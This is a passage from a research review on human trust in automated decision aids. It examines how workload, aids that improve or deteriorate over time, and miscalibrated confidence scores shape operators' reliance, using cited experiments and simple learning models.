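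Asking people to choose whether to use an aid avoids this problem. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, gave people this choice in three dissertation experiments. In the first, a warehouse simulation with two concurrent tasks, people used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. Making the work harder did not change how often they used it, but it didn't change their self-confidence either. In the second, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and the hardest. In the third, use depended on how demanding people found the work and on changes in the gap between their trust and their self-confidence.

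Patton's results suggest that difficulty affects use of the aid only when it is large enough for people to notice. They also show why a change in use can mislead researchers studying trust. If people's self-confidence falls, they will use the aid more even if their trust in it stays the same.

### Why demand might change the course of trust

Busy operators may notice fewer of the aid's errors. One might expect this to raise trust, but the effect depends on what else they overlook. The Beta model described earlier can illustrate the possibilities. Suppose that an aid is 80% reliable, a failure counts twice as much as a success, and trust starts at 0.50:

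| What the operator overlooks | Trust after 10 trials | After 50 trials | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Half of all successes and failures | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Half of the failures, which she takes for successes | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Half of the successes, which she doesn't count | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An operator who misses the aid's successes and failures equally often learns more slowly but reaches the same level of trust. If she mistakes failures for successes, her trust rises faster and further. If she remembers the false alarms that interrupted her but not the useful alarms, her trust does not rise at all.

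Hard judgements probably make an aid's errors harder to notice. Huegli and colleagues describe a simulated military detection task by Spain (2009) in which people reported noticing the aid's errors better when the images were clear. There is less evidence that a concurrent task has the same effect. In Sato and colleagues' 2022 experiment, hard tracking reduced the share of time people spent looking at the gauges only from 13% to 11%, and they handled false alarms just as accurately. They had apparently noticed most of the system's errors. People who gave tracking priority also looked at the gauges less than the others, yet load did not lower their trust in the system's performance.

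Under load, people may also lose more by checking an alert, because they have to look away from a difficult task. If each check lost them two points instead of one in the earlier example of Schuler's rule, checking alerts with a PPV of 0.3 or 0.7 would no longer be worthwhile. People should ignore the weaker alerts and follow the stronger ones without checking. Their behaviour would change in opposite directions, depending on the PPV, without any change in trust. This explanation fits Manzey and colleagues' experiment, in which people under load ignored more alarms, and Karpinsky and colleagues' experiments, in which they attended less to the gauges. It doesn't fit the airport results, because the X-ray image was always on the screen and screeners had no other task. It also can't explain by itself why trust ratings fell in the cockpit, although people who checked less would have less evidence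 about the aid.

If a demanding task changes reliance by lowering people's self-confidence, they should follow both the aid's alerts and its silences more often, even if their trust in it doesn't change. Patton's experiments support this explanation for decisions about whether to use an aid. The results for airport screeners support it only partly, because cluttered bags made screeners accept more of the aid's silences but fewer of its alarms. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, people's confidence after working alone did not predict their later use of the aid, so the explanation may apply mainly when people can switch the aid on and off.

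A busy operator may lack the capacity to interpret four alert labels instead of two. If so, likelihood alerts should lose their advantage as load increases. The performance results described earlier are mixed. A benefit of likelihood alerts appeared under hard tracking for Sorkin and colleagues' participants but not for Wickens and Colcombe's pilots. The effect of load on trust in likelihood alerts is unknown.

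Finally, people may blame the aid when their work as a whole goes badly. The memory experiment by Yang and colleagues found a mild form of this, as wrong advice reduced trust more when it led to a wrong final answer. If blame spread to other tasks, trust should fall most among people who do worst at them. The 2022 cockpit experiment gives some evidence against this. When tracking was hard, people who gave it priority fell well short of the personal target the researchers had set, while the others roughly met theirs. Only those who roughly met their target lost trust in the system's performance.

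None of these explanations accounts for all the results. The effect of a hard judgement may depend on whether the operator learns the correct answer afterwards. With feedback, a harder task could raise trust, because the operator more often sees that the aid was right when she was wrong. Without feedback, an operator who judges the aid by how often it agrees with her could trust it less. If harder images reduce her own accuracy from 90% to 60%, her agreement with an 80% reliable aid falls from 74% to 56%, assuming independent errors. The aid would then seem less reliable to her even though its accuracy had not changed. The airport screeners received feedback in 56 practice trials but none in the main test, so their situation was closer to the second case.

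### Measuring the trend under different demands

None of the cockpit or airport experiments followed trust through repeated use at different levels of demand. Karpinsky and colleagues compared trust between levels of load. In the two later cockpit experiments, each person completed the questionnaire once per level, after about ten minutes in 2019 and after 20 minutes in 2022. The airport researchers asked about trust once, at the end. Patton's third experiment came closest because it examined changes in trust relative to self-confidence, but a change in trust when difficulty changes is not a trend at constant difficulty. Any claim about how demand affects the trend in trust is therefore an inference from these single comparisons.

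The inference is uncertain because several trends could produce the same gap after 20 minutes. Trust might start lower under heavy load and then run parallel to trust under light load. It might rise more slowly but reach the same level later, as it would if busy people learned less from each trial. Or it might level off permanently lower. An employer would need to provide more practice if trust were only slower to rise, but might need to divide the work differently if it stayed lower.

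The drone task that Guo and Yang analysed would be a good basis for a direct test, because its participants already rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Researchers could make flying easy for one group and hard for another by changing how strongly the circle drifts. Each person should stay at one level throughout, because trust formed under light load would carry over to heavy load. The flying task should pause during each rating so that answering doesn't add to the load. Blurring the photographs for half of each group would separate the effect of a harder judgement from the effect of harder flying.

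A few additional questions could help distinguish the explanations. After a random tenth of the trials, researchers could ask participants whether the detector had been right, before giving them any feedback. The answers would show whether busy people overlook the detector's errors and whether they also overlook its successes. Occasional ratings of self-confidence would show whether it falls before people begin to follow the detector more. If people blame the detector for poor flying, their trust should drop after trials in which they flew badly, even when the detector was right.

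Such an experiment would need many more people than the cockpit studies had. Suppose trust ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, roughly as in Schuler's experiment, and a person's early and late ratings correlate at 0.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in how much trust changes under easy and hard flying, researchers would need about 160 people, 80 at each level of difficulty. Dividing the same people between binary and likelihood alerts would show whether the format affects the trend on average. Researchers would need about 640 people to find out whether heavy load alters the format's effect on the trend by ten points.

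## Aids that improve, deteriorate or state the wrong confidence

A detector's reliability can change during use because developers retrain it on new cases, sensors get dirty, the weather changes, or attackers learn to fool it. Operators then have to notice that its past performance no longer matches its current performance. In experiments that changed reliability partway through, trust often lagged behind the change, and in one group trust fell while the aid was improving.

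### Aids that get better or worse during the session

In 2024, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues published two experiments in which participants played geologists testing soil. On each trial, an aid recommended "blue" or "orange". An image of small blue and orange squares then appeared for 1.2 seconds, and the participant chose the more common colour, which covered 51% of the image. Participants did 300 trials and rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every ten. They knew that the aid's accuracy might vary between sampling locations, but got no feedback on its accuracy or their own.

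| Reliability over six blocks of 50 trials | Participants | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rose from 50% to 100% | 53 | Fell throughout |
| Fell from 100% to 50% | 45 | Held up at first, then fell |
| Rose from 70% to 100% by the fourth block, then stayed there | 49 | Rose for four blocks, then levelled off |

A 50% reliable aid is no better than guessing when there are two colours to choose from. People who started with this aid trusted it less and less, even in the last block, when it was never wrong. Yet their answers became more accurate as the aid improved, so they must have followed its advice at least some of the time.

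The people who started with the 70% aid showed the opposite mismatch. Their trust rose with the aid's reliability, but their accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%. The aid was always right in the last three blocks, so they could only be wrong by rejecting correct advice, which they still did on 15% to 20% of trials.

The lack of feedback may explain much of the first group's distrust. Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time on her own judges the aid by how often it agrees with her. As the aid's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, agreement rises only from 50% to 70%, assuming her errors and the aid's are independent. The table applies the Beta model to this case. A failure counts twice as much as a success, and the person starts with a firmly held trust of 0.60 (α = 60, β = 40).

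| Aid's reliability in the block | Trust after the block, with feedback | Trust after the block, judging by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Her trust would return to where it started if she received feedback, but would hardly recover without it. The model doesn't reproduce a fall that lasts to the end of the session, so something else must have contributed. Perhaps people who had decided the aid was useless stopped paying attention to it and so couldn't notice the improvement.

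Trust followed the aid's reliability more closely in people who were more confident in their own ability. This pattern would appear if people judged the aid by how often it agreed with them and the more confident people were also more accurate. As the aid improved from 50% to 100% accuracy, someone who is right 90% of the time would see agreement rise from 50% to 90%, while someone who is right 55% of the time would see it rise only to 55%.

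Rittenberg and colleagues recommend that automation should be about 70% reliable when people start using it. Their evidence for this figure is weak, because they tested only two starting points for an improving aid. They also recruited the 70% group later instead of assigning people to the two groups at random. In the first block, this group trusted its aid less than the other group trusted an aid that was no better than a coin toss, which suggests that the groups may have differed from the start.

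### When trust grows and when it falls

The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, where the experiments took place, concluded more broadly in a summary for general readers that people who use automation for longer often start to distrust it, especially if it is less than 70% reliable. The group that started at 70% is an exception, and trust has also grown in other experiments. Rittenberg and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which trust in a plant simulation rose steadily, fell when faults occurred and soon recovered.

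Trust in automated driving follows the same course. In a 2019 simulator experiment, 31 people played a game on a tablet while their car drove itself on a motorway. They received two requests to take over, and some also experienced a malfunction. Trust rose over the drive, dropped after the first take-over request or a malfunction, and recovered as the car kept driving without errors. In a second experiment, some participants learned beforehand why malfunctions happen and what the car would do. Their trust did not drop after the malfunction.

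Trust can grow in one experiment and fall in another because the aids make errors at very different rates. The car malfunctioned at most once, while the worst colour aid was wrong about 25 times in its first 50 trials. People in the car could also see it staying in its lane, but people judging colours had no such evidence that their aid had become perfect.

Trust in the same aid can also rise in people who expect little of it at first and fall in people who expect a lot. The lab's statement may therefore be right for poor aids, for aids that people expect too much of, and for work without feedback, but it doesn't follow that long use itself reduces trust.

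### Learning that an aid has changed

Students who received feedback after every decision adjusted slowly to changes in the aid's reliability. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which students classified vessels on a map as one of six types. Each student chose a type, saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The screen then showed the correct answer, and the student estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. The group published a third experiment with the same task in 2023.

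Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) describe all three designs in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* In total, 260 students took part, and none were warned when reliability changed.

| Experiment | Classifications per student | Aid's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, first | 160 | 75% throughout, or alternating between 95% and 55% every 40 classifications, starting with either |
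| 2022, second | 160 | 90% for 40, then 30%, 50% or 70% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
| 2023 | 120 | 60% or 90% for 40, then 75% for 80 |

Students with the steady 75% aid accepted its recommendations more often as the session went on. In the 2023 experiment, students used the aid too little at first and were slow to adjust. Use can therefore grow even if the aid does not improve, because people begin too cautiously.

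Deterioration had a larger effect than improvement. When the aid's reliability rose from 55% to 95%, students gradually accepted more of its advice. When it fell from 95% to 55%, another group's acceptance dropped by more than the first group's had risen. Part of any change in acceptance is automatic, because students are likely to accept a recommendation that matches the answer they have already chosen, and a better aid matches more often. But this effect is equal in both directions, so it can't explain why the fall was larger. A more likely reason is that people give more weight to failures than to successes.

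Students who had seen the aid perform poorly gave lower estimates of its reliability even after it had become reliable again. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students were more likely to accept advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than they were themselves. After a period of low reliability, however, students' estimates and their acceptance of advice diverged, so neither could be reliably inferred from the other.

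Strickland and colleagues used the students' estimates to compare several theories of learning, after excluding 20 students who seemed not to be engaged. One of the simplest theories, the delta rule, moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate),

where the outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The version that fitted best overall keeps two estimates, one with a slow rate and one with a fast rate. People report the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case they report the fast one.

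For students who started with the 90% aid in the 2023 experiment, the average fitted rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the threshold was 0.31. With these values, a student whose estimates both start at 0.90 would respond to two failures and a success like this:

| After | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| First failure | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
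| Second failure | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Success | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

One failure hardly changes the reported estimate, but a second in a row makes it fall steeply. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' experiment, where repeated failures had a sharp effect that the Beta model can't reproduce.

The slow estimate also explains why people take time to adjust to a lasting change in an aid's reliability. If reliability fell from 90% to 50%, the slow estimate would on average still be about 62% after 40 classifications.

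An equal-weight model, which is close to the Beta model and counts every success and failure equally however long ago it happened, did poorly. Strickland and colleagues could clearly identify a best model for 83% of the students, and the equal-weight model was best for at most 9% of these in any condition. Yet a similar model described most people's trust in the drone detector well. That detector's reliability never changed, so old evidence was as useful as new. The studies also asked different questions. Asking about the aid's next classification invites people to think of the last one, while asking how much they trust the aid may not.

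Learning also varied widely between people. Depending on the condition, 7% to 47% of the clearly classified students showed no sign of learning, and others changed their estimates in occasional large steps. A person with a constant learning rate keeps reacting to new failures, even though the average estimate across many people can level off near the aid's true reliability. The average can therefore be flat whether people would respond quickly if the aid deteriorated or have stopped monitoring it.

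### Checking less and noticing later

A long run of good advice can make people look less carefully. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch studied this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid suggested a diagnosis, which participants could verify by opening the relevant readings. In the first experiment, 56 engineering students worked without an aid or with one of three aids that automated different amounts of the job.

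As the aids kept giving correct diagnoses, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, though they still opened more than 90% of the essential ones. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it, but only seven of them had skipped an essential reading. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

These 18 students spent no longer on readings that contradicted the aid than on readings that supported it, whereas students who caught the error slowed down sharply. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some people had looked at the readings without taking them in. Counts of cross-checking can therefore overstate how closely people watch an aid, and attention may start to decline before checking does.

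The second experiment, with 88 students, tested how experience leads to this. Two groups saw the aid diagnose five faults correctly before a critical failure, and two saw it diagnose 20. In each pair, one group had also seen the aid fail at the start. Manzey and colleagues conclude that failures had stronger effects than a record of correct diagnoses. They describe two opposing processes. In the first, correct advice raises trust, so the person checks less. Because the aid is usually right, checking less usually has no bad consequences, and the person checks even less. In the second, a failure interrupts this pattern and the person starts checking again.

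That leaves operators poorly prepared for an aid that deteriorates gradually. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, examined how large an unannounced loss of reliability must be before people report it. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was 75% or 90% reliable. In each of 12 scenarios, participants got used to the aid over at least 60 training trials, then did 100 more in which its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. They checked the aid's judgements and pressed a "Failure" button when they thought it had become worse.

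The fitted model gives these chances that a typical participant would have pressed the button:

| Loss of reliability | 75% aid, within 20 trials | 75% aid, within 60 | 75% aid, within 100 | 90% aid, within 20 trials | 90% aid, within 60 | 90% aid, within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 14% | 31% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 5 points | 5% | 40% | 68% | 3% | 28% | 55% |
| 10 points | 14% | 73% | 91% | 14% | 79% | 94% |

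Participants usually did not report even a ten-point loss during the first 20 trials. Tan and colleagues calculated that, after 100 trials, a loss had a 50% chance of being reported if it was 2.5 points for the 75% aid or 4.6 points for the 90% aid. They suggest that people who expect an aid to be very reliable dismiss early errors as bad luck.

The false reports complicate that interpretation. By the end, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a loss in the 75% aid when there was none, compared with 9% for the 90% aid. People with the 75% aid were more willing to press the button, whether or not anything had changed. With the 90% aid, reports depended more strongly on the size of the loss. That makes statistical sense, because a ten-point loss doubles the errors of a 90% aid from 10 to 20 in 100 trials but raises those of a 75% aid only from 25 to 35. High reliability may make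 people slower to report a small loss and also make a larger loss easier to recognise.

Ordinary operators would probably take longer to notice a decline than the participants, who knew that the aid might deteriorate, checked its judgements and had a button for reporting the problem. The busy operators described earlier check less, have other work to do and have not been asked to look for a decline.

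### When the aid states the wrong confidence

Machine-learning systems often attach a confidence score to each judgement. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the judgements with a score of 80% are correct. A likelihood alert gives the same information more coarsely, and it can also be miscalibrated.

An alert that was accurate when a designer tested it may later overstate the chance of a fault if faults become rarer, even if the detector hasn't changed. In the chemical plant experiments, 30 of every 100 containers were faulty and 14 of the 16 red alarms were correct, a PPV of 0.88. If only three in 100 were faulty and the detector worked as before, the PPV would be 0.34. Operators who had learned to act on red alarms without checking would then be wrong about two times in three.

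Such confident errors may do lasting damage to trust. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game in which they saw an AI system's answers and its confidence. A few wrong answers with high confidence reduced people's trust and their success in the game, and recovery was very slow. Correct answers with low confidence also did harm, though of a different kind. The researchers inferred trust from people's bets, so they measured something closer to reliance than to a stated attitude.

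If a false alarm that a likelihood alert labels "possible" harms trust less than one from a binary alert, a false alarm labelled "almost certain" may harm it more. Adding confidence information without keeping it accurate could therefore reduce operators' trust, and the reduction would be justified.

An aid's wording can also convey confidence. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants sorted simulated security alerts with an AI system that was right about some and misleading about others. Some participants accepted more of its recommendations over time and decided faster. Others began to override it after an early error and kept doing so when it improved. Participants were more likely to accept assertive recommendations than hedged ones, and a run of confident recommendations sped up the move towards automatic acceptance.

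These patterns resemble those in the vessel experiments, but the evidence is weaker. Malamas and Koutras don't state how many people took part and report no statistical tests. They attribute lasting resistance to early misleading advice, yet they write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. If so, differences in resistance must come from how people reacted to the same early errors. The experiment measured acceptance and overriding, so a growing tendency to follow the system doesn't show that people reported more trust in it.

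Tatasciore et al. (2024) separately varied how much of an aid's reasoning people saw and whether they saw its prediction of its own accuracy in each case. Participants who saw more of the reasoning used the aid more accurately and reached correct decisions faster. This benefit came from the reasoning, so it isn't evidence that showing confidence scores helps.

Security alerts are also the subject of a simulation by Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. They conclude that badly calibrated confidence makes analysts miss attacks, but no analysts took part. A computer applied three fixed rules to the scores that two standard classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, gave to records of network traffic:

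| Rule for investigating an alert | Missed attacks, logistic regression | False alarms, logistic regression | Missed attacks, random forest | False alarms, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of at least 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw score of at least 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated score of at least 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The 0.7 rule represents an analyst who takes the scores at face value and acts only on high ones. The 0.09 rule comes from assuming that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the same calculation as for weak warnings in the chemical plant. The 0.09 rule greatly reduced missed attacks but increased false alarms.

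The simulation can't show how much calibration contributed. The first two rules both use the raw scores and differ only in the threshold. The third uses calibrated scores and a much lower threshold, 0.09, which would reduce missed attacks by itself. A fair test would also apply the 0.09 threshold to the raw scores. Chowdhury and Tanvir added a safety rule for uncertain alerts, those with calibrated scores between 0.45 and 0.55, but it never changes a decision because the 0.09 rule already sends all of them for investigation.

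Real analysts might not use a fixed threshold. They might act on high scores at first, notice that many were wrong and then ignore the scores. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned an experiment to see how 40 people respond to the different displays. Participants would rate their confidence in their own decisions, but they would not find out whether those decisions were correct or repeatedly rate their trust in the system. The experiment could show whether calibrated scores lead to better decisions, but not how trust changes as people discover that an aid's confidence is wrong.
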